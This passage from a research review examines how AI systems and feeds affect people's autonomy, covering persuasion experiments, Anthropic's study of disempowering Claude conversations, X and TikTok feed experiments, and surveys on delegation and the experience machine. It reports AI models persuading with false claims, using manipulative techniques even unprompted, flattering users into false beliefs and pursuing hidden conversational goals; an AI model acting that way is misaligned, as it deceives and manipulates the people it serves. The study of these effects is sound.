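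The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The rules also explain part of the difference, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

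The experiment gives little reason to think that the AI understood its listeners better than a champion debater would, but it could produce relevant facts much faster than anyone can type. An AI system would keep that advantage in most written exchanges, where its replies aren't deliberately delayed. In these conversations, though, it had only a few minutes with a stranger. The capability gap could be wider for a system that had talked with someone for years, which would be closer to the case philosophers worry about.

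### Reasons or pressure

Persuading someone with accurate reasons doesn't necessarily reduce their autonomy. Suppose a voter opposes a railway because she thinks it will cost twice as much as it will, and an AI system shows her a reliable estimate. If she changes her mind, she is still basing her opinions on reasons, and now has better ones. It doesn't matter that the system could out-argue her. We should worry more if a false estimate would have changed her opinion just as much.

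In these conversations, false claims apparently persuaded people about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims each persuader made and checked them with an automated system. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

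That doesn't mean they stopped reasoning. A juror who believes a convincing forged letter may reason well from it, and the fault lies with the forger. But her verdict depends on the forger's honesty without her knowing it. People who can't check an AI system's claims similarly depend on whoever built and instructed it.

More claims might persuade more people for at least three reasons, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons, at least if the claims are true and relevant. In the third, 30 weak arguments could persuade more people than three good ones, which is closer to pressure.

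Some of the evidence suggests that the AI persuaded people more by giving reasons than by building rapport. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their enjoyment and their sense of being understood fell by about half as much. But the slowed AI was only as persuasive as the debaters, even though it made about 12 claims in a conversation and the reported effect of coaching implies that they made only four or five. The debaters must have been doing something else well, or extra claims must have less and less effect.

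True claims can still mislead if someone has chosen all of them from one side. A voter who hears 37 facts in favour of a railway and none against is in a similar position to the woman whose booking assistant left out her favourite holidays. To find out whether reasons or pressure changed people's opinions, researchers could keep the number of claims constant and vary their quality, then tell people which claims were false and see whether their opinions moved back. If an opinion did not move back after most of the claims supporting it proved false, it was probably not based on reasons.

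### Telling people about the influence

Disclosure seems like an obvious remedy for hidden influence. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly with nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options or making them much more expensive or difficult to choose. A typical nudge is a default, such as a pre-ticked box.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form, with an option already selected, about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about this default beforehand and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced their choices in both cases. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that a default raised contributions to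 climate protection, and that telling people about its purpose, its likely influence or both made no significant difference.

Announced defaults don't seem to feel oppressive either. In *The Influence of Nudge Transparency on the Experience of Autonomy* (2020), Jonas Wachner and colleagues used a default to encourage people to answer a longer questionnaire. They found little sign that the default made people feel less autonomous, whether or not it had been explained. A few extra questions are a small matter, though, and people might feel differently about a default that cost them a month's wages.

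The warning about the slanted writing assistant had as little effect as these announcements. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". But such a warning is harder to act on than an announcement about a default. People who know about a ticked box can see the alternative and choose it with one click. Knowing that a writing assistant is biased doesn't tell a user what she would have thought without it, so she can't work out how much to correct her opinion.

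A label saying that a message comes from AI reveals even less, because it doesn't mention any bias or goal. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an answer that they knew came from an AI algorithm. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was trained for the task, but it was biased. Participants changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed, compared with 0.3% where it agreed.

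Suspicion may not be enough to protect people either. With purchases, more people mentioned a hidden motive when the manipulative agent had a list of tactics than when it didn't, but about as many moved to a harmful option. Suspicious people may have resisted better, but if so, the agent with the list must have persuaded more of the others.

A warning that has no effect doesn't prove that people have lost control. Voters know that a candidate's speech is one-sided and can still be right to find it convincing. Some of the people who used the slanted assistant may have heard the warning, considered the arguments and agreed with them. The researchers could have tested this in the second experiment, where they had recorded everyone's opinion weeks earlier, by showing each person their old and new answers and asking which one they stood by. If someone preferred the new answer and could explain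 why without the assistant's help, that would be some reason to consider the opinion their own.

Knowing about an influence restores control only if the person can act on that knowledge. Someone who can refuse the help, undo the result or consult another source may be able to counteract the influence. For example, a writing program could ask people to record their opinion before it made any suggestions, then show them what they had written at the end. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside each biased suggestion. Such warnings might help people reject suggestions, but in her first experiment, even people who rejected every suggestion changed their opinions.

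### Months later, and without instructions

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes, but in September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had discussed policies, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave no more than others when they received a new bonus four and a half months later.

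A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect. That is reassuring about one chat with a campaign's chatbot, but less so about an assistant that people use every day, because each conversation might renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The experiments also provide little evidence about what AI systems do when nobody asks them to persuade. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong slant, and Sabour and colleagues rewarded their agents for causing harm. Akbulut and colleagues tested the question more directly in simulated conversations about public policy, with a language model playing the user. Manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of replies when the model being tested was told to manipulate, in 22.3% when it had a goal but no such instructions, and in 1.9% in a control condition. All three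 figures may be too high, since the first two are more than double the corresponding figures from conversations with real people.

The model seems to have manipulated people mainly because it had a side to argue for. Many organisations outside the laboratory could give it one. If a lobbying group asked the model to win support for a policy and told it not to deceive anyone, about one reply in eleven might still contain a manipulative technique.

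## Studies of systems in everyday use

A system can affect how people run their lives without arguing for a position. Someone might ask an AI assistant whether her partner is lying to her, have it write the message that ends the relationship, and send the message unchanged. The assistant may only have done what she asked. Researchers have to look outside the laboratory to find out how often people hand over their judgement like this.

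*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might submit a public comment that it wrote for her and that doesn't reflect her views.

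A conversation seldom reveals what a person values or what she does afterwards. The researchers therefore mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI. In a severe case, she says she trusts only its ethical guidance.
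- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. In a severe case, she does this in many areas of her life.

They compare this potential to a doctor's position. A patient depends on the doctor for treatment and for understanding the illness, so the doctor could easily mislead him, but most doctors don't. The same is true of an assistant. A man who asks which of two jobs better fits the priorities he has just described is delegating a decision about his values, but he may still be governing his own life.

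### How the conversations were rated

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also wrote summaries of what happened in them. The researchers used separate software to group similar summaries, which let them study common patterns without reading anyone's messages. Anthropic gives these rates in its own account of the research:

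| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The rate was about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. Anthropic's account gives slightly higher figures for these three subjects, between 5.6% and 9.5%. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, was below 1%. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks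 about her marriage.

The ratings are less precise than the table suggests. Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but a program that called every conversation "mild" would also score over 95% unless at least 5% of the test conversations were severe. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate could distort their count. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to 1 in every 2,000 conversations, about two-thirds of the reported severe cases would be mistakes. The first filter erred in the other direction, discarding a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

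### What people and the assistant did

Reality distortion potential came mostly from flattery. Users described a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically (with words like "CONFIRMED"), and they built on its answer. Claude made things up much less often. In cases involving value judgements, users typically asked whether they or someone else had behaved badly, and Claude gave a verdict, for example that a partner was "toxic". In cases involving actions, Claude most often wrote a complete message or plan that the user seemed to adopt without changes.

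In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user appeared to have acted against their own values. These were roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who come to regret a message may never tell the assistant.

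Regret is an uncertain sign of lost autonomy, though. Some users who had sent a message written by Claude said afterwards that "it wasn't me", which sounds like the alienation in Christman's test, but these messages had often led to rejection or a quarrel. People also regret messages they wrote themselves when the reply is unkind, and some of these users might have been proud of the same message if it had worked.

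Anthropic emphasises that users took an active part. They asked for verdicts and scripts, and rarely objected to what they got. This is an important difference from the laboratory experiments, where the persuaders were hidden, but voluntary use covers a wide range of cases. A person who asks an assistant whether to shower or eat first has chosen to ask, but that is little evidence that she could easily refuse the answer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common in these conversations.

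### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used a different sample to look for changes over time. It contained more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

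The increase began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the release can't be the whole explanation. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems. The share could also rise because different users are leaving ratings. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and a better model then leaves 40 of the other 95 users with nothing to complain about. If those 40 stop leaving ratings, the share rises from 5% to about 8% (5 in 60), even though such conversations are as common as before.

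For all three kinds, users gave more thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted someone else's, but this is partly true by definition, because expressions of regret counted as signs. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably, since from their point of view the assistant had helped them discover the truth.

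The ratings don't show that people like being disempowered, because a user rates a whole conversation, and nobody knows how she would have rated a version in which Claude had asked what she thought. But developers have reason to worry if they use such ratings in training. They often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common, so training on its scores alone would do little to reduce them.

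Two of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which built the assistant and the models that rated its conversations. Anthropic also holds the conversations, so outsiders can't check the ratings against the original text. The researchers did publish their rating instructions, which other developers could apply to their own products. The results aren't especially flattering to Anthropic, which is some reason to take them seriously. They may not apply to other assistants, which behave differently and attract different users.

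### Following an assistant's advice

Since a log ends when the conversation does, it usually can't show whether people followed the advice or benefited from it. In a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues found that participants readily took the advice but that their well-being was no better for it (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised AI, says participants reported following the advice after 20-minute conversations about topics like health, careers and relationships. Sharma and colleagues report that neither this trial nor a similar one by Kirk and others found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

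A person who says she followed advice might have done the same thing without it. If she already meant to see a doctor about her knee and her assistant recommends it, she can truthfully report that she followed the recommendation. The lack of a lasting benefit isn't evidence of harm, since most conversations with sensible friends probably don't make people measurably happier months later.

For autonomy, it matters more whether people would have followed bad advice just as readily. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI if its justification was poor, so they pay some attention to reasons. They may pay less when the advice is pleasant to hear, since a person who is told she is in the right has little motive to examine the argument. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whose work Sharma and colleagues cite, studied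 real conflicts between people and found that talking to a flattering AI made people less willing to repair the relationship.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Feeds influence people even when they haven't asked for advice. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow.

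Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X was not involved. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about a quarter had used the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest the algorithmic one. The table compares those who kept their old feed with those who had to switch.

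| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right and made them give more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. The effects seem to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

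Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, moving the index by less than 0.02 standard deviations. A small sample can't explain this, because the group that began on the algorithm was three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people began following while the algorithm was on. The algorithm showed them more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and some people began following conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feed too. For people who had switched to the algorithm, that feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than for people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would therefore leave much of its influence in place.

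The experiment doesn't show whether the effect can be undone, because nobody in it turned the algorithm on and then off again. A different group turned it off, and they had probably used it for much longer and had never chosen to leave the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it. A direct test would take people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithm and return a random half of them to the chronological feed.

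Elster's test for adaptive preferences is hard to apply here, because it requires restoring people's old circumstances and seeing whether their new opinions survive. Switching back to the chronological feed isn't enough, since users still follow the accounts they found through the algorithm. A user could in principle also restore her old list of accounts, but she would need to remember which ones she had found that way, and she might by then enjoy reading them.

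The experiment shows that the algorithm changed some opinions, but not whether it did so by giving people good reasons. The result also comes from one platform, X, in the summer of 2023, and X can change its algorithm at any time. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. It didn't test switching one on, so the two sets of results are compatible.

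### Telling a feed to stop

Most people want to keep getting recommendations but with, for example, fewer videos about diets or none about betting, and platforms offer buttons for this. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* describes how the non-profit tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with the help of 22,722 volunteers who installed its browser extension.

Mozilla randomly divided the volunteers into five groups, all of whom could click "Stop Recommending" on a video. In four groups, the click sent YouTube a different message: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth, it sent nothing, so Mozilla could compare each real control with a placebo. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* reports that "dislike" prevented only 12% of unwanted recommendations and "not interested" 11%.

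9to5Google reported the objection that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work. The objection may have some merit, because Mozilla's figures depend on which later videos count as unwanted. Someone who rejects a cooking video, for example, might dislike the presenter but still want recipes.

Researchers may also find a smaller effect because of which page they look at. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), "not interested" was the most effective button, but none of the methods tested significantly reduced the unwanted recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. Nearly half of the people surveyed didn't know the "not interested" button existed. Those who knew about it thought it worked less well than "don't recommend channel", although it worked better in the audit.

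TikTok's feed depends more on what people watch than on whom they follow. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the feed's controls with automated accounts on simulated phones. They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, then had each copy behave differently. Comparing the copies shows directly whether the outcome would have differed if the user had acted differently. Human users can't make this comparison because they can't watch the same feed twice.

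One test used copies of an account that had watched a lot of cookery videos. Cookery then made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped it, and 4.75% for copies that marked each cookery video "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of a new account, even though these copies watched each video before rejecting it. The button worked, but it is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on the video.

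Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests on cookery, fitness and sports betting. Some accounts began watching a topic again after rejecting it with the button or skipping it for 200 videos. The researchers call it a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 tests when the account had only skipped the topic, and in 5 when it had used the button.

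Whether a relapse is a failure depends on what the user wanted. A user who lost interest in cookery and later takes it up again will be glad to see it return to her feed. A user who pressed the button because she was trying to stop gambling is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who has a desire and also a desire not to act on it. She would want her earlier instruction to hold even when she weakens, as did the man who gave away the key to his drinks cabinet. TikTok has no obvious way to tell these two users apart, because they press the same button and then watch the same kind of video. A setting that blocked a topic until the user had waited a week to unblock it would let users indicate which kind of instruction they meant.

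The difference between Mozilla's 11% and the 84% reduction in the TikTok test doesn't show that controls have improved, because the figures come from different platforms and the automated accounts rejected every video on a topic, which few people would do. The accounts also didn't like or share anything, follow anyone, or find a new interest to replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have a real effect and still disappoint users.

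### Rare harms and average effects

Suppose Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude's advice causes people to leave partners they would otherwise have stayed with. It could use its logs to count how often Claude recommends leaving, but not to determine how many of the people who received that advice would have left anyway. Auditors could give Claude each partner's account of the same quarrel and check whether it always sides with the one who is typing. This would test how Claude responds to a given account, but it would not measure how the advice affects what people do.

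Only a randomised trial could measure the effect on separations. Researchers might give half of a large group an assistant that asks for the user's own view before offering an opinion, give the rest the ordinary version, and compare how many in each half were still with their partners a year later. Even then, they would not know which separations were mistakes or which decisions were really the users' own.

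Trials are also bad at finding rare harms. The 1.5 million logged conversations included more than 1,100 with severe reality distortion potential. At that rate, if 5,000 people each had one conversation with Claude, we would expect about four such conversations. Those four people could suffer badly without noticeably changing the group's average well-being. The finding that advice from AI has no lasting effect on average well-being is therefore consistent with serious harm to a few people and great benefit to a few others.

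### When users see the strategy

None of these methods shows how people understand an influence once they know about it. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot called Day and gave it a hidden goal for each conversation. Over a month, 22 adults talked to it for about 75 hours in total. The researchers then interviewed them, gradually showing them Day's instructions, the profile it had built of them and its goals.

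Participants described having some control over their conversations with Day, but not all of it. When Day suggested a direction, they would follow it, answer curtly or tease Day, and Day would then insist or give way. Some felt pushed when Day kept returning to one subject, and they thought it was deliberately taking over when it said it was bored and wanted to talk about something else. But participants could always end the chat, which Day could not do.

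After seeing the strategy, some participants felt empowered by knowing how Day worked, while others were disenchanted. This is close to what Christman's test requires, since people learned how something had influenced them and then reacted to it. But disenchantment with a chatbot is different from alienation from oneself. A participant could resent Day's hidden goal and still be glad she had talked to it about her childhood.

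Participants' accounts after such a reveal are also an unreliable record of what influenced them at the time. People in the choice blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, and someone who has just read a chatbot's instructions can easily see their effects everywhere in her old messages. The study had 22 participants and used a chatbot built for research, so it is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how common each one is.

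Yun and colleagues recommend that chatbots reveal their goals and their picture of the user whenever the user asks. This would preserve the pleasure of the conversation for people who don't want to know how the chatbot is steering them. It would do less for people who suspect nothing. Most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief went on believing it, and they would have had little reason to ask.

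## What people say they want in surveys

The people who talked to the chatbot Day were judging an influence they had already experienced. In surveys, people can also judge arrangements that don't exist yet, such as a life in which a hidden system supplies the feeling of control. The closest question researchers have studied in several forms is about a machine that supplies every feeling a person has.

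### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted. A customer picks her next two years of experiences from a large library, then floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know she is in the tank.

Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug into the experience machine for life, and concludes that we care about more than how life feels from the inside. He says we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. Philosophers mostly use his argument against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself.

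The protector god would leave people in contact with reality, including real friends and meals, but it might have arranged the successes they take credit for. Nozick also describes a "result machine", which is closer to this case. It produces in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. He still finds it disturbing, because it would live our lives for us. In 1989 he added that we want to choose actually and freely, and "not merely the appearance of that".

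Most people refuse the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 84% of the 79 first-year students presented with Nozick's offer preferred reality. In a later study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), the figure was 71%, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

It is harder to find out why people refuse. Someone might doubt that the machine would work, feel unable to abandon her family, or find the tank disgusting. Hindriks and Douven therefore also asked about less invasive offers, including an "experience pill" and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The experience pill, like the machine, provides a feeling without its usual cause, while the functioning pill could make someone better at doing things herself. A person who values autonomy could therefore accept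 the functioning pill and refuse the other two offers without contradicting herself.

### Changing the question

People might also refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have. Researchers call this preference status quo bias when it is unreasonable. Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by telling undergraduates that they were already in the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he told some that they were really in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

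Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo. He asked students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. Boris now had to choose one of the two permanently, and he would forget having chosen.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people could value reality and still advise Boris to choose a much more enjoyable life. Rowland gave 81 people a version of the scenario in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

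| Study | Whose life, and what the choice was | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | One's own, starting in reality | 16% |
| De Brigard | One's own, starting in the machine, with prison outside | 87% |
| De Brigard | One's own, starting in the machine, with Monaco outside | 50% |
| De Brigard | One's own, starting in the machine, with a very different life outside | 59% |
| Weijers | Boris's, happier in the machine | 55% |
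| Rowland | Boris's, equally happy either way | 10% |

Half of the people De Brigard asked to imagine leaving the machine for a real life in Monaco chose to stay, though all of them should have left if people cared only about reality. Only about 24 people answered each version of the question, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Staying might also be reasonable. *Experience machine experiments* describes an argument by the philosopher Basil Smith that people may stay to keep their existing relationships. That reason would not apply to the protector god, because switching it off would leave those relationships intact. A survey could ask half of its respondents whether to create a protector god, and ask the other half whether to remove one that already exists. If most people in each group said no, they would probably be responding to the status quo more than to the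 AI.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. He also points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life know that it is virtual and really decide what their characters do, while the person in Nozick's tank does neither.

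Rowland's result is the best evidence that people value reality for its own sake. Of the eight people who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. But when happiness is equal, even a very slight preference for reality can settle the choice. When Weijers's students had to recommend either reality or much more enjoyment, about half recommended the enjoyment. The comparison is rough because the two groups came from different populations and read somewhat different descriptions, but it suggests that most people give reality some weight and that many would trade it for enough happiness.

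In 2011, Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% advised Boris to choose it. In 2012, he told a new group that people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 55% advised Boris to choose it. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups of about 120 and 80 students. The students may also have overlooked a few words in a long description, and most of what happened in the machine was unreal under either wording. Still, the results don't suggest that making Boris's autonomy an illusion put many students off.

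### Choosing among Tegmark's futures

A survey linked to *Life 3.0* did include the protector god, one of Tegmark's twelve futures. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked people which of these futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, and who should be in control if it arrived. The Future of Life Institute published the first 14,866 people's answers as charts, which it promised to keep updating, but gave no written figure for the protector god.

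Any such figure would be hard to interpret, because anyone could take the survey and readers of the book were especially likely to hear about it. If 20% of the public would choose the protector god, but these people were twice as likely as everyone else to take part, about 33% of respondents would choose it. Surveying ten times as many people in the same way would not correct the error.

People may also be willing to accept a scenario that isn't their favourite. Someone who would be content under the protector god might still prefer the egalitarian utopia, in which humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live together peacefully, and her answer would then not count towards the protector god's share.

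The votes for the protector god and the benevolent dictator don't clearly show whether people want to know about an AI that has power over them. The dictator also enforces strict rules, according to Conn's summary, so some people might choose the hidden protector god just to avoid the rules. A better survey would describe two AIs with the same powers and rules, one hidden and one known, and ask whether each would be acceptable.

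### Wanting more control over AI

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of American adults. Half of them said that AI in daily life worried them more than it excited them, and most would have liked more control over its effects on them. They might have been thinking of better settings, a right to refuse AI, or new laws. We also can't tell from their answers whether a convincing setting that did nothing would have satisfied them.

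A much larger survey by Anthropic, described in *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026), asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they hoped for and feared from AI. About a third of the hopes they described were for more time, money or mental bandwidth. About a quarter were for better and more fulfilling work, and about a fifth were for learning, healing or growing.

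People can have these hopes and still want control. A father who lets an assistant prepare his tax return gives up some control over the return but gains some control over how he spends his Sunday. Whether this leaves him with more autonomy depends partly on what he wants to do with the day, and on whether the assistant has influenced what he wants.

Attitudes can shift within a couple of years. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They asked who should make seven kinds of decision, ranging from identifying fake news to releasing prisoners. These are the average shares across all seven:

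| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The share who found it "not at all acceptable" for AI to make the decision also rose, from 24% to 30%. Two-thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of people and AI. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news stories about the failures of language models contributed to the change. They can't establish the cause because they had no comparison group unaffected by the AI boom. The second survey is three years old, and AI systems now do far more on their own.

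Wanting a human to decide is different from wanting to decide for oneself. If a bank replaces its lending algorithm with a loan officer, an applicant has no more control over the loan, though she may find the officer easier to argue with. The survey doesn't show whether people wanted someone to argue with or just trusted human judgement more. The researchers also told respondents to disregard "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", so the answers are a poor guide to what they would think of a protector god.

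### Handing over the work

People can now let AI agents carry out a whole task, so how much to delegate has become a more practical question. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 US adults who had already used AI how much of a task they would want it to do if it could do all of it. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life.

Participants wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over emotional support. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do much more of the work. Those who feared that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do slightly less. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the researchers had adjusted for the other answers.

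The researchers also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work but want to keep final authority themselves. For example, one participant wanted an assistant to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

The evidence for this preference is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving, choosing or overriding what the AI did, while 48% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Some people may have taken their right to say no for granted, since the question didn't ask about it, while others may have been happy to do without it. Asking directly who should make the final decision would separate the two groups.

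Having the last word also doesn't protect a person from agenda control. The paper opens with an imagined morning when a woman taps to approve four of her agent's proposals. One is a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding, and although she approves it, the agent chose which flight to show her.

People who say they want to approve an agent's decisions may not examine them closely once it makes dozens a day. Researchers could measure this by having the agent occasionally propose something users would clearly dislike, such as a flight that lands after a wedding they plan to attend, and counting how often they approve it.

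### Learning about the risks

Citizens can't approve each decision their government makes, but they may still feel more or less in control of it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how this feeling responds to information about AI. Their 1,198 UK participants each read three short texts, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about bail. Some texts described human officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and emphasised the benefits, either alone or with one of these risks:

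- **Dependency:** the government could lose the human skills it needs to manage without AI.
- **Contestability:** people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions fully.
- **Assessability:** people might be unable to see how the AI reaches its decisions.

After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control, both on scales from 1 to 7. Average trust was 3.21 after reading about human officials and 3.71 after reading only about the benefits of AI, but the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the text also described any one of the three risks, trust fell below 3.21 and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

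Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". A government might win trust with efficient AI, use more AI, and lose that trust as people learn about the risks. The experiment supports part of this prediction, since the same people can trust a government more and feel less in control of it. The experiment can't show what happens over years, when people would judge the system by their own dealings with it as well as by a paragraph describing it.

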